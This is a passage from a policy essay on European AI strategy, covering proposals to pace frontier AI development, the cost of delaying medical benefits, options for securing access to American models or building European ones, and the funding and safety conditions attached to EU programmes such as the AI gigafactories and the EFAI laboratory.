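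Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, made the most specific criticism. He called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. He objected to a few large companies deciding what is dangerous, choosing their own inspectors and asking for an exemption from competition law. This fairly describes the voluntary parts of the September plan, and it fits OpenAI's November proposal even better. It fits Amodei's second essay less well, because under it a public agency could block his own company's models.

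The companies do have a commercial motive for supporting coordinated pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A European competitor could reasonably read that as a promise to keep the current leaders ahead.

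Safety advocates can reply that their case doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI don't sell AI models, and their proposals would hurt the leading companies far more than his would. According to Constantin, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories asked the US government in July, two months before Amodei's essay, for a way to pace development. Outside inspection also doesn't have to come with a slowdown. Delangue of Hugging Face supports embedded evaluators even though he wants AI to speed up.

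On sovereignty, the advocates answer that a limit at the frontier wouldn't stop a European company from catching up to that limit. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant for European firms because they first need to close the technological gap. If he is right, a limit set at the level of today's best models would hardly hold them back, though rules requiring heavy paperwork from every developer could.

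### Would a slowdown keep the leaders ahead?

Whether Lescure is right depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose a European developer is 12 months behind an American one, and both would improve at the same speed without a slowdown.

| Rule | Effect on the European developer |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | Stays 12 months behind |
| Everyone slows to half speed | Faces the same gap in ability, but needs 24 months to cross it |
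| Only developers at the frontier slow to half speed | Catches up after 24 months |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | Catches up after 12 months |

Lescure's complaint applies to the rule that slows everyone equally. The other two limits would help those who are behind and leave less power with one or two companies. A company that mainly wanted to protect its position would prefer equal slowing, so Europeans could test the Americans' sincerity by proposing a ceiling instead.

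However, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies under a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train models. When the limit rose, the leaders might jump ahead again. Followers would also have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones so closely, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 to 7. A European developer that also relied on copying the leaders would probably catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

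The worst rule for Europe would be one that only delayed the release of new models. American companies could keep improving and using their models internally, while competitors would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead over China, and perhaps widen it. Any limit should therefore cover internal models as well as released ones. A public authority should set the limit, and small developers should bear none of its costs until they approach it. Leading companies should share their safety methods with those that reach it.

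American supporters of pacing want to keep the US lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure, politicians can always say that the time to slow down hasn't come.

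ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that the United States has more room to slow frontier AI than many politicians assume. Limits on American compute would reduce the country's lead over China, but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. Chinese developers are also short of chips. An American slowdown might therefore be possible before a global pact exists, although a long one would eventually eliminate the lead.

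### What delay would cost patients

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Any slowdown that delays treatments will leave other families in the same position, and its supporters have to count those deaths among its harms.

Suppose stronger models would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives a year in the EU, and a one-year slowdown delays all of them by a year. The delay would then lead to 100,000 deaths that the treatments would have prevented. The EU has about 450 million people, so the slowdown would still save more European lives than are lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.02 percentage points. For a catastrophe that would kill one million Europeans, it would have to lower the chance by more than 10 percentage points. The case for a slowdown that delays medical treatments therefore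 depends mainly on the risk of the very largest catastrophes.

The more people expect AI to achieve, the more they should expect to lose by delaying it. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Nearly five million people die in the EU each year, and if AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 2.4 million preventable deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to lower the risk of total catastrophe by about half a percentage point. Someone who thinks that risk is 10 percent might still support the delay, but someone who puts it at 0.1 percent should oppose it, because the risk could not fall by that much.

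Slowing frontier AI won't necessarily delay treatments by the same amount, though. If hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, finding new ones a few months later may hardly affect patients. If researchers lack good candidates, each month of delay in research could delay treatment by a month. Drug companies and regulators could help settle this by publishing how long promising candidates wait for a trial, and why.

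Researchers could measure the rest with an experiment. They could randomly give some drug-discovery teams the newest frontier model and others the best model from a year earlier, then count how many of each team's candidates passed laboratory tests. Hospitals could do the same for difficult diagnoses. The difference between the groups would be a direct estimate of how much a year of frontier progress helps medicine. The laboratory results could arrive within a year or two, well before anyone knew how many of the drugs worked in patients.

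## Should Europe build its own frontier AI or secure access to others'?

A slowdown might give Europe time to catch up, but its governments would still have to decide where hospitals, laboratories and factories should get the strongest AI. They could bargain for guaranteed access to American models, back a European company that builds its own, or pool money and computers in a public laboratory, an idea often called a "CERN for AI". Europe has begun work on all three but has secured much less money than the announcements suggest.

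In April 2026 the European Commission's AI Office convened more than 100 people from AI companies, investors, universities and think tanks. They thought the next one to two years could be decisive, according to the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). They wanted Europe both to build frontier AI and to secure access to foreign models, and they considered weaker models an imperfect substitute. Their report isn't official policy, and some of them work for European developers that would gain from public support.

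*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), published by an independent group in September, calls guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial. It focuses on securing that access from foreign developers because a successful European project would have "extremely high costs". The strategy's backers include the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*).

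Both groups expect Europe to badly need frontier AI within a few years. Hospitals don't need it yet, since the AI that has helped patients so far is specialised. But every way of getting frontier AI takes time, so Europe can't wait until the need is obvious.

### What a guarantee would have to include

A contract with Anthropic would not have kept its models running in Europe in June, because the US government can overrule the company. A reliable guarantee would have to bind that government or leave Europe with something that still works after a US order to cut off access.

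The weakest useful promise would be advance notice, such as 90 days for a bank to move to another model. An agreement between governments could go further and exempt hospitals, banks and power companies from future export controls. A US president could still break it, though doing so would put some strain on relations with Europe. The strongest guarantee would be a copy of the model's weights in a secure European data centre, so that European staff could run the model if the American service stopped. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends building a high-security data centre under European control, and such a site could hold the copy. But the US government would have to approve the transfer and would worry about theft. The copy would also become outdated, so Europe would need regular updates.

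In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, the investor Judith Dada proposes that Europe make itself the best place for American companies to build data centres, in return for guaranteed access to their AI for science, cyber defence and the armed forces. Dada wants Europe's share of the world's AI compute to rise from 5 to 20 percent within five years, which would take tens of gigawatts. Industry estimates put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at around $50 billion, including chips, so ten gigawatts would cost about $500 billion. American companies would pay much of that, but European governments would have to provide permits, power lines and new generating capacity.

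A company with $50 billion of equipment in Portugal would have a strong reason to lobby against a cutoff, but it would still have to obey one. The trade therefore makes a cutoff less likely, though it would not protect a hospital if a cutoff happened.

Negotiators could agree on notice periods within months, but building the data centres would take years. Even testing rights for one agency, ENISA, took more than three months to settle after Anthropic offered them.

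### Europe's bargaining strength

Europe could, in theory, answer a cutoff by withholding the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) doubt that this would work well. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They conclude that geopolitical sensitivities and other countries' worries about spreading such powerful systems limit Europe's leverage.

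Those security worries are the harder obstacle. An American official who believes that a model could help someone build a weapon won't release it in exchange for lower tariffs. Europe's leverage is therefore likely to be weakest in negotiations over the most dangerous models.

A ban on ASML exports would also first hurt companies it isn't aimed at. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, would lose deliveries of new machines, and a few years later there would be fewer chips for everyone, including European data centres. The US government could retaliate quickly, because ASML's light sources come from its own subsidiary in San Diego. A ban would also give American investors a strong reason to fund a competitor. The Dutch government, rather than the Commission, decides on ASML's export licences. ASML is probably most useful as a deterrent against a cutoff of European access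 to frontier AI.

Using access to Europe's market as leverage has a similar problem. The EU was the largest trading partner of the United States in 2024, with $976 billion in total trade, according to Negele and colleagues. But if Europe shut out American AI to punish a cutoff, Europeans would lose the models they were trying to keep. Trump's threats over the Google fine suggest that he would also retaliate, and many European countries rely on the United States for defence.

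A smaller step would be more credible. Public hospitals and ministries could favour suppliers that promise notice before access ends, offer a copy of the weights or make it easy to switch to another model. This would cost little and would reward the companies best placed to lobby the US government.

Dada also wants a coalition of countries that each control part of the supply chain, such as South Korea with its memory chips and Japan with its chipmaking equipment. The AI Office's experts likewise recommended working with trusted partners. A coalition would be harder to ignore than the Netherlands alone, but the US government could split it by offering one member a private exemption like the one Britain asked for in June.

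The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* argues that true sovereignty is about "leverage and choice" rather than ownership. That is mostly right, but a buyer with no alternative has little leverage or choice. Even a weaker European model would improve the terms Europe could get for American models.

### What a European developer would need

The AI Office's experts give priority to computing power and energy. Agenda Digitale (2026) reports that in 2025 industrial electricity cost on average more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States. The experts suggest special zones where data centres could get all their permits from one office, perhaps on the sites of old coal plants. They also want more capital for growing companies, clearer rules on using copyrighted and personal data in training, and a technology visa that workers could keep when they move between member states.

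Europe starts far behind. In spring 2026, the two leading American developers had combined annualised revenue of about $60 billion, while European frontier developers together earned about 1 percent as much as their foreign competitors. *Sovereign Compute*, by the newsletter writer aicentral, reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in February against 13,800 Nvidia chips at a new data centre near Paris. Even if each of those chips equalled three H100s, OpenAI had about 40 times their combined compute at the end of 2025.

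Matching OpenAI and training one strong model are very different goals, though. The compute for a single training run is easy to estimate:

chip-hours ≈ training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × 3,600)

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $140 million to $210 million, which a medium-sized European country could afford.

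Developers spend less on the final training run of a frontier model than on the many failed experiments that precede it and the chips that later answer customers' questions. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and development, with only a minority going to the final training runs of released models. In *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, written for the think tank Bruegel in 2024, Bertin Martens said that catching up with the big American computing centres was already too expensive for EU budgets. He still seems right about overtaking the leaders, which would probably take tens of billions of euros a year. A developer that followed some months behind could copy much of their work and might need only a few billion.

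Timing is a problem even for a European developer that aims only to follow the leaders. The large data centres Europe is now planning will open in late 2028 at the earliest, so the first models trained there would probably appear in 2029, after the period the experts consider decisive. A developer could start sooner by renting chips from American cloud companies, but it would then depend on them.

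In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to train a large European model. The consortium gets up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared public supercomputing capacity for a year, and must build an open-source model with 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. The model could be very useful to a Latvian ministry, but its size alone won't make it as capable as Claude. As aicentral points out, there is no runner-up to take over if EUROPA fails.

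Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is instead offering €125 million to teams from across Europe that want to find new kinds of AI, with up to €15.5 million for each finalist. Jano Costard, who runs the competition, says Europe can't compete with Anthropic's current products and needs new approaches, according to Večernji list's *Europa više ne želi ovisiti o Americi*. Most such attempts will fail, but they are cheap, and a success could be worth far more than a belated equivalent of GPT-6.

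### A "CERN for AI"

The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* argues for pooling resources internationally to reach the scale that frontier AI demands, much as European countries jointly pay for particle accelerators at the CERN physics laboratory that none could easily afford alone. The project would use Europe's planned data centres for compute, EU data policy for training material and the RAISE programme for scientific know-how.

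On 2 December, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a smaller version, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a planned non-profit laboratory. Its founders put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. About €800 million of that would come over five years from private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German group Schwarz, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are also considering giving it 100 million chip-hours a year on public machines.

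That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock. If the chips performed as well as H100s, and the laboratory could use enough of them together, it could do one training run of 10²⁶ operations a year, with little computing time left for the experiments needed beforehand. EFAI would get roughly €200 million a year, while CERN spends more than €1 billion.

However, EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world, simulation, new training methods and tools for science, rather than on a replacement for Claude. A model of the physical world might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. This research is sensible for a public laboratory because it may take too long to pay off for private investors, but it won't help a bank that loses access to its American model in 2027.

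The organisers hope to start operations in the second quarter of 2027. They still have to choose a director, set up two legal bodies and secure the computing time. International science projects can be slow. CERN's largest accelerator started up about 14 years after its members approved it. An AI laboratory does not need a 27-kilometre tunnel like the accelerator's, but seven governments can still take a long time to agree on where the money goes.

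A consortium of states would own EFAI, which would make it harder for one leader to misuse the laboratory. The laboratory itself would hire the researchers and choose the projects. EFAI's founders want open science, as at CERN, but CERN can publish discoveries such as the Higgs boson because they don't help anyone carry out cyberattacks. Some of EFAI's results could. The founders have not yet settled the licences for its models, and they should decide which results the laboratory may withhold before it produces a dangerous one.

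| | Guaranteed access | European developer | Pooled laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps | Agree terms with developers and the US government, then secure a backup | Find power, chips, capital and staff, then train and sell models | Agree on ownership and funding, then hire researchers and share compute |
| Rough cost | Fees and infrastructure, with American companies paying for much of the compute | A few billion euros a year to follow, tens of billions to lead | €1 billion over five years for EFAI, far more for frontier models |
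| Time | Months for simple terms, years for data centres | Probably 2029 with new European data centres | Research from 2027, with no date for a frontier model |
| Effect on misuse | Small if Europe vets users and guards any copy | One more developer whose models could leak or escape | Similar, and worse if it publishes dangerous models |
| Effect on concentration | American companies keep control, but cutoffs do less harm | Adds an owner outside US control | Adds several owners who must agree |

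### How much money is there?

European leaders often quote large sums for AI, but most of the money hasn't been committed yet. The biggest project would build up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. Only about €1 billion of its total budget of about €30 billion is committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

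According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU will pay up to €100 million each for four smaller gigafactories and €200 million each for three larger ones in the first phase, or €1 billion in all. It could pay another €4 billion in the second phase. Member states have to match these sums, which brings public funding to €10 billion, and the Commission expects private investors to add at least €20 billion.

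| Plan | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lumi-AI supercomputer in Finland | €387.8 million | Contract awarded |
| Gigafactories, first-phase EU money | €1 billion | Reserved, no sites chosen |
| Gigafactories, second-phase EU money | €4 billion | Planned for the next EU budget, from 2028 |
| Gigafactories, national money | €5 billion | Depends on which bids win |
| Gigafactories, private money | At least €20 billion | Expected |
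| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | Proposed, no budget yet |
| EFAI laboratory | More than €1 billion | Announced, partly in kind |
| "Tech sovereignty" as a whole | At least €500 billion | Estimate of what Europe needs |

The contract for the Finnish supercomputer was the sixth under an older programme of smaller "AI factories", according to ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Of the items in the table, it is the closest to actual spending. The €1 billion reserved for gigafactories is 0.2 percent of the €500 billion that von der Leyen says Europe needs. She has promised to propose how to finance the rest, The Brussels Times reports.

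The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would buy shares in European companies working on AI, chips and quantum computing, so that they don't have to rely on American growth capital. The Commission proposed it on 25 November and wants it to operate by 2028, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*. Mediafax's *Europa versus SUA și China. Planul de 50 de miliarde de euro* reports that the Commission hopes to attract up to six euros for every euro of EU money. At that ratio, the EU would need to contribute about €7 billion to reach €50 billion. An independent manager would choose the investments, which should reduce the temptation to favour companies for political reasons.

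At the Paris summit on 2 December, Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens promised to work together on AI. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models, and other members of the group plan chip design centres, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). The French presidency estimated that the projects, if successful, could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. The declaration gives no breakdown of each company's investment, as Libnanews' *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces* points out. Another 80 companies presented projects worth more than €3 billion.

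OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024, more than all the EU money planned for the gigafactories over several years. In November 2025 Sam Altman put the company's future commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure is also planned rather than actual spending, but it is for one company and is more than twice what von der Leyen says all of Europe needs. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* reports that large American technology companies together expect to spend over $600 billion on data centres in 2026.

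The seven gigafactories would have at most 600,000 advanced chips between them, going by the limits in Observator News' *UE a lansat un program de 30 mld. € pentru 7 gigafabrici*. If each chip equalled three H100s, the sites together would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Start-ups, universities and public bodies across Europe would have to share it. The AI Office's experts say the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow sixfold in the 18 months that builders have to open a site, so a gigafactory's planned capacity would be a much smaller share of the world total when it opened than when the contract was signed.

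Some researchers doubt that compute is what Europe lacks most. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says the Commission seems to assume without good grounds that it is. The Berlin think tank interface warns that the sites can work only if planners secure enough demand from the start. Large American clusters often have a frontier laboratory as their main customer, and Europe has few companies that could fill that role. Although the programme is meant to reduce dependence, renting the space to an American laboratory might not be a bad result, since it would keep the chips in use and could be part of a deal on access.

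### Would another frontier developer add to the danger?

A European frontier developer could cause accidents, have its model weights stolen or lead its rivals to take less care. Competition can do harm even if the newcomer is as careful as everyone else. As an invented example, suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is then 4.9 percent, and a sixth developer raises it to 5.9 percent. If the extra competition also makes everyone slightly more careless, raising each developer's chance to 1.1 percent, the total reaches 6.4 percent.

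A European developer a year behind OpenAI wouldn't make OpenAI hurry, but it would also be less useful to Europe if access to foreign models were cut off. The closer the developer came to the frontier, the better it would protect Europe against a cutoff and the more it would pressure its competitors to hurry.

Supporters of building reply that dependence is the greater danger. Virkkunen said in July that developing Europe's own capabilities would be expensive but failing to build leading models would cost more, according to cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. After the June cutoff, the European AI Forum, an industry group, said of AI that "those who do not control it will be controlled by it." Its members would profit from a rush to buy European products, but the cutoff had just shown that dependence was a real danger.

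Another cutoff is probably much more likely than a catastrophe caused by a European laboratory. It would also be easier to recover from, because hospitals and banks could eventually find other software, whereas nobody could undo a pandemic. Whether Europe should build its own AI therefore depends on what it builds. To survive a cutoff, it needs models good enough to keep hospitals and banks working, which is a much lower standard than the best in the world.

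A European model about as capable as the best open-weight models would add little danger, because criminals can already download those. It would still protect most users if foreign providers cut off access. Europe could start with a foreign open-weight model, but it should also be able to train its own, because China has proposed export controls on model parameters and Chinese developers may stop publishing their best work. For the few tasks that need the very best model, such as searching critical software for flaws, Europe would do better to bargain for access.

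This combination is cheaper than trying to build the most advanced models and fits von der Leyen's wish to slow the strongest ones. A serious weakness is that if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a model six months behind might be nearly useless against an attacker with the newest one. Europe would then need either a very strong guarantee of access or an agreement that stopped the leaders from widening their lead.

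### Safety conditions for public money

The EU can't make a foreign company accept stricter rules than the law requires, but it can attach conditions to its own funding, and to some extent it already does. EUROPA had to commit to following the AI Act, working openly and giving the public broad access to its models. Those are good terms for a model well behind the frontier, but if the model were stronger, the commitment to openness could require the developer to release dangerous capabilities.

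Funding contracts should therefore let an outside safety board delay or refuse publication. The Centre for Future Generations also wants research into making open models harder to misuse. Under a European Commission funding call for 2027, projects "could" focus on resisting attacks and hidden backdoors, but they don't have to. The EU could instead reserve a fixed share of publicly funded compute for safety research. Anthropic's share of compute for safety research was 6 percent in one week of July, so even 15 percent would be a large improvement.

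Conditions on public funding could also fill gaps in the AI Act. A company that accepted the money could agree to show its strongest models to the AI Office before using them internally, report accidents during tests as well as after release, and respect any limits that governments later agree on for frontier AI. Europe would then be in a much better position to ask American companies to do the same.

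Foreign companies can buy European developers, as Canada's Cohere did in April 2026 with Aleph Alpha, once one of Germany's main hopes in AI. If the EU helps pay for a developer's models, it should also have the right to block the developer's sale or keep a working copy of the weights.

The gigafactories are a good place to enforce such terms, because four-fifths of the EU money is due in the second phase and the Commission could withhold it from any site that failed a security test. The Commission should also require operators to know who is training large models on their machines. A site with 100,000 chips as good as H100s could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so a yearly inspection would come too late.

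Developers could turn the money down if the conditions were too burdensome, and the richest ones would. Smaller European companies have fewer ways to get that much compute, so they would probably accept reasonable terms if they knew them in advance, but at present they often can't find them out. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) warns that the EU increasingly shapes AI through funding decisions, which are much harder to scrutinise than laws. Publishing the safety terms of each contract would let companies plan for them and let outsiders check whether the Commission had enforced them.
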